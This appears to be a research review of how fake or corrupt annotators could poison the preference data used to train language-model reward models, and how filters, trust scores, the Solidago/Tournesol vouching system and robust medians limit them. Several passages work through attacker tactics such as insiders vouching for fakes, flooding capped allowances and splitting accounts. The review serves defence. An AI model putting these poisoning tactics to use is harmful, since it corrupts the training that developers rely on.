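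When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13 points higher on average, so removing inconsistent annotators made the data stricter as well as cleaner.

It isn't clear that the stricter judgements are better. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to contradict themselves, which could explain part of the link. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that age, politics and other personal traits explained little of the inconsistency, so the problem was not confined to one kind of annotator. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

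None of this involved sybils, and a consistency filter would be a poor way to find them because an operator who always votes for the same company may be more consistent than any honest annotator. The 18.6% figure shows how much the choice of filter matters. A developer who filtered this dataset to remove a few fake accounts could change more of its labels than those accounts had.

### Conditions that favour each defence

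The choice depends mostly on what share of the accounts could be sybils. If an operator can afford to open enough accounts to reach half of the total, robust aggregation rules give no protection, and the developer has to keep fake accounts out. If wages, contracts or identity checks hold the share to a few per cent, the median's error is small, and a filter has to be very accurate to do better.

The evidence a filter uses matters almost as much. Payment records and credentials don't depend on what someone thinks of an answer, so a filter based on them is less likely to wrongly remove annotators mostly from one side of a dispute, unless people who lack credentials or bank accounts share certain opinions. A filter that flags unusual votes is better suited to questions with right answers than to questions of taste.

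Robust aggregation works better against insiders because they pass every identity check, so only a limit on each account's influence contains the damage. If the data has no account labels, a developer can't set that limit and depends on whatever filtering the vendor did before delivery.

Trusted judgements can, in principle, overcome the one-half limit and help when honest annotators are in the minority. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that an organiser who rates a few items personally can pick out nearly all the good ones, even if most of the other raters are hostile. The number of ratings required from each person does not grow with the size of the crowd. If half of the items are good, half of the raters are reliable and the organiser accepts 10% bad items, the formula gives about 200 ratings for the organiser and about 160,000 for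 each rater, leaving out constants and logarithms. The figure for each rater is nearly 70 times the average number of conversations per annotator in HH-RLHF, so this version of the method requires far too many ratings from annotators to be practical.

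## How can detection, identity and aggregation work together?

Identity checks and detectors can keep the sybil share low enough for a robust rule to work, and the rule can limit the damage from accounts that get through. In the simulated hospitals, a credential gate followed by a median withstood both sybils and insiders. Open sign-up is harder to protect, because no authority licenses annotators. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for this case. Since September 2023 it has run Tournesol, a site where volunteers compare YouTube videos and say which ones deserve a wider audience. Over 10,000 active users have made more than 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos on the site.

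### Trust from email addresses and vouches

Anyone can join Tournesol, but Solidago gives each account a trust score from 0 to 1. Users get full trust if they verify an email address from a domain where one person can't easily obtain many addresses. The World Health Organization's domain would qualify, unlike a free email service's. Everyone else starts at zero and gains trust when other users vouch for them.

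Vouching revives a problem that Douceur described, because fakes who get in can vouch for more fakes. Solidago's algorithm, LipschiTrust, limits this by making each user pass on less trust than they have. If a user vouches for n people, each of them receives

$$\frac{\beta \times \text{the user's trust}}{5 + n}, \qquad \beta = 0.8$$

The 5 keeps an extra vouch from sharply reducing the value of earlier ones. The algorithm adds up what each account receives, caps the total at 1 and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

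Hoang and colleagues prove that a user's vouches can change the total trust of all accounts by at most

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta} \times \text{the user's trust}$$

where the user's trust is what they would have without their own vouches. With β at 0.8, a corrupt user with full trust can create at most 4 units of trust, however many fakes they vouch for. Ten fakes who also vouch for each other would share about 1.1 units, and 100 would share about 3.2.

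The limit applies to each corrupt user separately, so ten of them could create up to 40 units. It also depends on which email domains are trusted, since one person could hold several fully trusted accounts if their employer lets staff create extra addresses. Full trust is also harder to reach for honest people without a suitable address. A vouch from a fully trusted user who has vouched for nobody else is worth 0.13, so a newcomer needs eight of them.

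### A cap on untrusted accounts

Tournesol's users wanted untrusted accounts to have some say, so Solidago gives these accounts limited voting rights. For each video, it calculates T, the total trust of everyone who compared that video, and allows low-trust accounts at most 2 + 0.1T units of extra weight between them. It distributes this weight by raising every account below a common minimum weight to that minimum. The minimum can't exceed 1, so one or two untrusted accounts can't use the whole allowance.

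| Trusted weight on a video | Most that untrusted accounts can hold | Their share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.2 | 52% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 3 | 23% |
| 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 100 | 12 | 11% |

When trusted accounts have a total weight of 30, untrusted accounts can hold at most 5 of the 35 units, however many there are. When the trusted weight is only 2, untrusted accounts can hold 2.2 of 4.2 units, a majority. The cap therefore protects popular videos much better than videos with few ratings.

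An attacker with inside help can exploit both limits at once. If a corrupt insider and the fakes they vouched for make up 5 of the 30 trusted units, and other fakes use the whole 5-unit allowance, the attacker holds 10 of 35 units, or 29%.

Flooding the site with accounts also hurts honest newcomers, who share the same allowance. Suppose ten of them compare a video that has a trusted weight of 30, so each has a weight of 0.5. If 90 sybils join, each account's weight falls to 0.05, and the honest newcomers' combined weight falls from 5 to 0.5.

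### From comparisons to a score

Solidago fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model to each user's comparisons separately. Users compare videos on a scale from −10 to 10 to show which they prefer and by how much. The system also estimates the uncertainty of each user's scores, and uncertain scores affect the final result less.

Users' scores aren't directly comparable, because someone who watches only excellent videos may score a good one below average. Solidago adjusts each user's scores to match those of a reference group on videos both have compared. The group is the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1, so an attacker needs some trust as well as heavy activity to distort the common scale.

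The system then combines the scores for each video. The basic rule is a regularised median, which is the value m that minimises

$$\frac{m^2}{2L} + \sum_u w_u\,|m - \theta_u|$$

where θ is a user's score for the video and w is their voting weight. The sum alone would give an ordinary weighted median. The first term pulls the result towards zero and ensures that an account of weight w can move it by at most L × w. Tournesol sets L to 0.1. If one fully trusted user gives a video a score of 50 and nobody else has rated it, an ordinary median would be 50, while the regularised median is 0.1.

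Tournesol uses a regularised 20th percentile instead of the median, to favour videos that nearly everyone likes over divisive ones. This probably makes it easier to lower a video's score than to raise it, because low scores need only a fifth of the weight to reach the 20th percentile. Untrusted accounts can hold that share whenever the trusted weight is below about 13, although the regularisation limits how far they can lower the score.

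### Items that few people have rated

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) introduced the regularised median for use when each person rates only a few items. With its voting method, F malicious voters can move any item's score by at most F × L, where L is the limit for a single voter, even if they are the only people who rated that item.

That guarantee applies to each account separately, so an operator with 1,000 accounts could still have 1,000 times the influence of an operator with one. Solidago therefore caps the total weight of untrusted accounts, at 2 units on a video with no trusted raters. With that weight, they can raise the video's displayed score, on a scale from −100 to 100, to at most 19.6, just below the 20 that Tournesol requires before it recommends a video. Hoang and colleagues make this calculation for two contributors, but the cap extends it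 to any number of untrusted accounts. Another 0.04 units of weight would raise the limit to 20.

Limiting influence also slows down honest voters. Allouah and colleagues consider voters who agree perfectly but use different scales. They prove that their method recovers the shared scores, up to a change of scale, if every two voters have rated enough of the same items differently and each item has more than this many ratings:

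$$N_0 = \frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between two items' scores}}{\text{smallest non-zero gap}}\right)^2$$

For four items with true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2, and L at 0.1, the formula requires 1,280 ratings per item. Halving L strengthens the protection but doubles this requirement. Tournesol's videos have averaged about 11 comparisons each, though the method may work with far fewer ratings than the theorem requires. Allouah and colleagues also conjecture that no method with this kind of protection can always recover a preference that a majority, but not everyone, shares.

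In their tests, 150 simulated voters rated 300 items. Honest voters rated about 8% of the items and malicious voters rated all of them. If 10% of the voters were malicious, a typical item would get 15 malicious ratings and about 11 honest ones. Setting the limit L to 0.1 made the method more resistant to malicious voters than setting no limit, and reduced accuracy only slightly when nobody attacked. But when ratings were very sparse, a plain median of rescaled scores did better, because too few voters had rated the same items for the method to match their scales.

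### What the tests of Solidago covered

Hoang and colleagues tested the whole system on 30 simulated users and 50 items, repeating each test 100 times. Untrustworthy users scored items opposite to the honest consensus. With L at its lowest setting of 0.1, the final scores still correlated positively with the true ones when most users were untrustworthy. (The paper says "a majority of trustworthy users" here, but the argument makes sense only if this is a slip.) When most users were trustworthy, higher values of L gave more accurate results.

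The simulated attackers were easy to keep out because every user with initial trust was honest and untrustworthy users vouched only for each other, so none of them could gain trust. The test therefore left out corrupt insiders and honest people whom an attacker tricks into vouching. It also used a regularised median instead of the 20th percentile that the live site uses.

Hoang and colleagues report how many people use the live site and that several active users welcomed the change, but they don't report a test with known sybils. Their theorems cover separate steps, and they acknowledge that they have no security guarantee for the whole system.

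For security reasons, Tournesol also lets users affect the scores of only the videos they have compared. A reward model lacks this protection, because a vote on one answer can shift its scores for others. Scoring general features such as politeness has the same drawback, because a successful attack on one feature affects every answer that has it.

### Lowering weights or removing accounts

Solidago never removes an account because of its votes, and a developer can also reduce the weight of suspicious accounts instead of removing them. The table adds this option to the earlier 60-to-40 example. The sybils all choose B, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags ten honest B voters. A's correct share is 60%.

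| Sybils | No filter | Remove flagged accounts | Halve their weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 | 57% | 66% | 61% |
| 20 | 50% | 65% | 57% |

Halving the weights gives a smaller error than removal in all three cases, because it partly preserves the honest votes. If all the flagged accounts vote the same way, the best weight is roughly the share of them that are honest, so when only 15% of flags are right, each flagged account should keep about 85% of its weight. But an operator who expects a weight of one half can recover the lost influence by doubling the number of accounts, unless the developer also caps their total weight.

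Experiments on reliability weights have mostly dealt with low-quality annotators. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with 12 annotators, two of them adversarial. With three judgements per item, a reliability-weighted vote and a simple majority were both 81.2% accurate. With seven, weighting raised accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%, while Dawid and Skene's method reached 97.0%. Without the adversarial annotators, weighting made no difference. These adversaries were wrong more often than chance, which a careful sybil operator would avoid.

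Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply weights to language-model training with a method called RGPO. It estimates each annotator's reliability in much the same way as Dawid and Skene, then gives each pair of answers a weight of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh\!\left(\frac{1-H}{\lambda}\right) + 1\right]$$

H measures disagreement among the annotators, weighted by their reliability, from 0 when they all agree to 1 when they split evenly. λ controls how strongly agreement affects a pair's weight. With λ at 1 and equally reliable annotators, a pair they all agree on gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair they split 3 to 2 on gets 0.51.

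The researchers report that RGPO outperforms standard methods, but they designed it for inconsistent feedback, not sybils. Two sybils among five judges can't outvote three honest people who agree, but they can reduce the response pair's weight by about 40%. A pair with only one judge, like most of InstructGPT's, always counts as unanimous, so if that judge is a sybil, the vote gets full weight.

Weights can also encourage operators to split their activity across accounts. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) analyses voting rules for cryptocurrency groups that are meant to restrain large holders, such as giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one account would have 100 votes. If the only cost of splitting is a fee of one token per extra account, the best split gives that person 5,000 votes. The same problem would arise in preference data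 if a developer weighted accounts by the square root of their activity. One account with 1,000 votes would get a weight of about 32, while 50 accounts with 20 votes each would get a combined weight of about 224.

### Different signals for admission and audit

Solidago bases trust scores on email addresses and vouches, so users don't lose trust for holding unusual opinions. However, a trusted user who starts voting dishonestly also keeps their score. A later audit could catch such users with evidence not used to admit them, such as voting histories or changes between collection phases.

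Suppose an identity check misses 20% of sybils and an audit then misses half of those. If the misses are independent, 10% of the sybils survive both. But if the operator rents accounts from people who passed the identity check honestly, the check misses all of them and half survive the audit. The two steps also remove honest annotators. If the identity check wrongly rejects 3% of them and the audit removes 5% of those left, the developer loses almost 8% of its honest annotators.

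Auditors don't have to test every annotator directly. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018) presents a way to pay crowd workers for accuracy while giving gold questions to only some of them. It estimates the other workers' accuracy from how their answers correlate with their peers' answers. Sybils could exploit this if they served as each other's peers, so a developer should compare suspicious accounts with people it has already checked.

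*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) examines whether annotators vote according to the preference model that reward training assumes, and how to motivate them to do so. Such an audit could expose careless annotators, but someone with consistent aims who runs fake accounts might pass it.

Tournesol lets users keep their comparisons private, which protects people who might face retaliation. It gives private comparisons half the weight of public ones because outsiders can't audit them.

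### A small set of trusted ratings

When honest annotators are in the minority, their votes alone can't show who is honest. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reviews methods that estimate each annotator's reliability and reverse the votes of those who seem to lie. In one such model, an annotator with reliability q prefers answer i to answer j with probability

$$q\,\sigma(\Delta s) + (1-q)\,\sigma(-\Delta s)$$

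where Δs is the gap between the answers' scores. Replacing every q with 1 − q and reversing every score gap leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The votes therefore fit equally well whether the method has identified the liars correctly or mistaken them for the honest people.

A few ratings from the developer can help show which raters are honest. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues assumes that honest raters approximately agree about which items are best, so they form a large cluster. If at least a quarter of the raters are honest, there can be at most four separate clusters of that size. The developer rates some randomly chosen items and picks the cluster that best matches those ratings. Since two raters may have no items in common, the method must find the clusters from patterns across the whole dataset.

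The theorem holds even if attackers collude and know exactly how honest raters behave. It assumes that the developer rates items after everyone else, so attackers can't adapt to those ratings. But it also assumes that honest raters make independent errors and roughly share the developer's ranking. With preference data, the developer could therefore keep the raters who share its tastes and discard an honest group with different ones.

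An operator can also make the trusted ratings less informative by having its accounts vote honestly on most pairs. If the accounts differ from honest annotators on only 5% of pairs, trusted ratings of 200 random pairs would include about ten that could expose them. The developer could concentrate the ratings on likely targets, such as pairs that mention companies, but it would have to guess the operator's aim.

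### Checking whom the filter removed

A developer can estimate what share of the accounts a filter removed were sybils by investigating a random sample of them, using evidence the filter did not use. Facebook's security staff did this for groups of accounts that SynchroTrap had flagged. In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 accounts, a detector flagged 90 sybils and 495 honest people. If investigators checked 50 of these accounts and found eight sybils, the developer could conclude that roughly 7% to 29% of the flagged accounts were sybils.

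The same approach is much less informative about sybils the filter missed. Only ten would remain among the 9,415 unflagged accounts, so a random sample of 500 would contain at least one about half the time at best. Investigators also need independent evidence such as payment records, because rechecking the same votes could repeat the filter's mistakes.

The developer should also compare the opinions and backgrounds of removed and retained annotators, then train the reward model with and without the removed votes. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose consistency filter changed many of the majority's judgements, suggest matching the response to the cause of inconsistency. A developer might exclude or down-weight people who have no real opinion on a question, but should rewrite a question that people interpret in different ways. The developer can't detect these differences in interpretation from consistency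 alone, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may answer very consistently.

Appeals could recover some of the honest people whom a filter removes. Suppose the 90 flagged sybils belong to ten operators with nine accounts each, and a successful appeal requires a live identity check that admits each person once. If 60% of the removed honest people appeal successfully, 297 return. Each operator could also recover one account, so ten sybils would return. This assumes operators cannot hire other people to appeal for them. Researchers do not appear to have tested appeals on preference data, and annotators who earn little from each account may not bother to appeal.

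### Keeping account labels through to training

Solidago's personal scores and voting weights, RGPO's reliability estimates, and consistency audits all depend on account labels. These labels can be random identifiers, so the training data doesn't have to include names.

Labels also make it possible to undo damage. Tournesol takes about 40 minutes to recalculate its scores, so it can remove a fake account's comparisons and produce new scores the same day. A reward model would have to be retrained, which costs more. After several collection phases, the developer may also have to return to a version of the language model from before the sybils joined.
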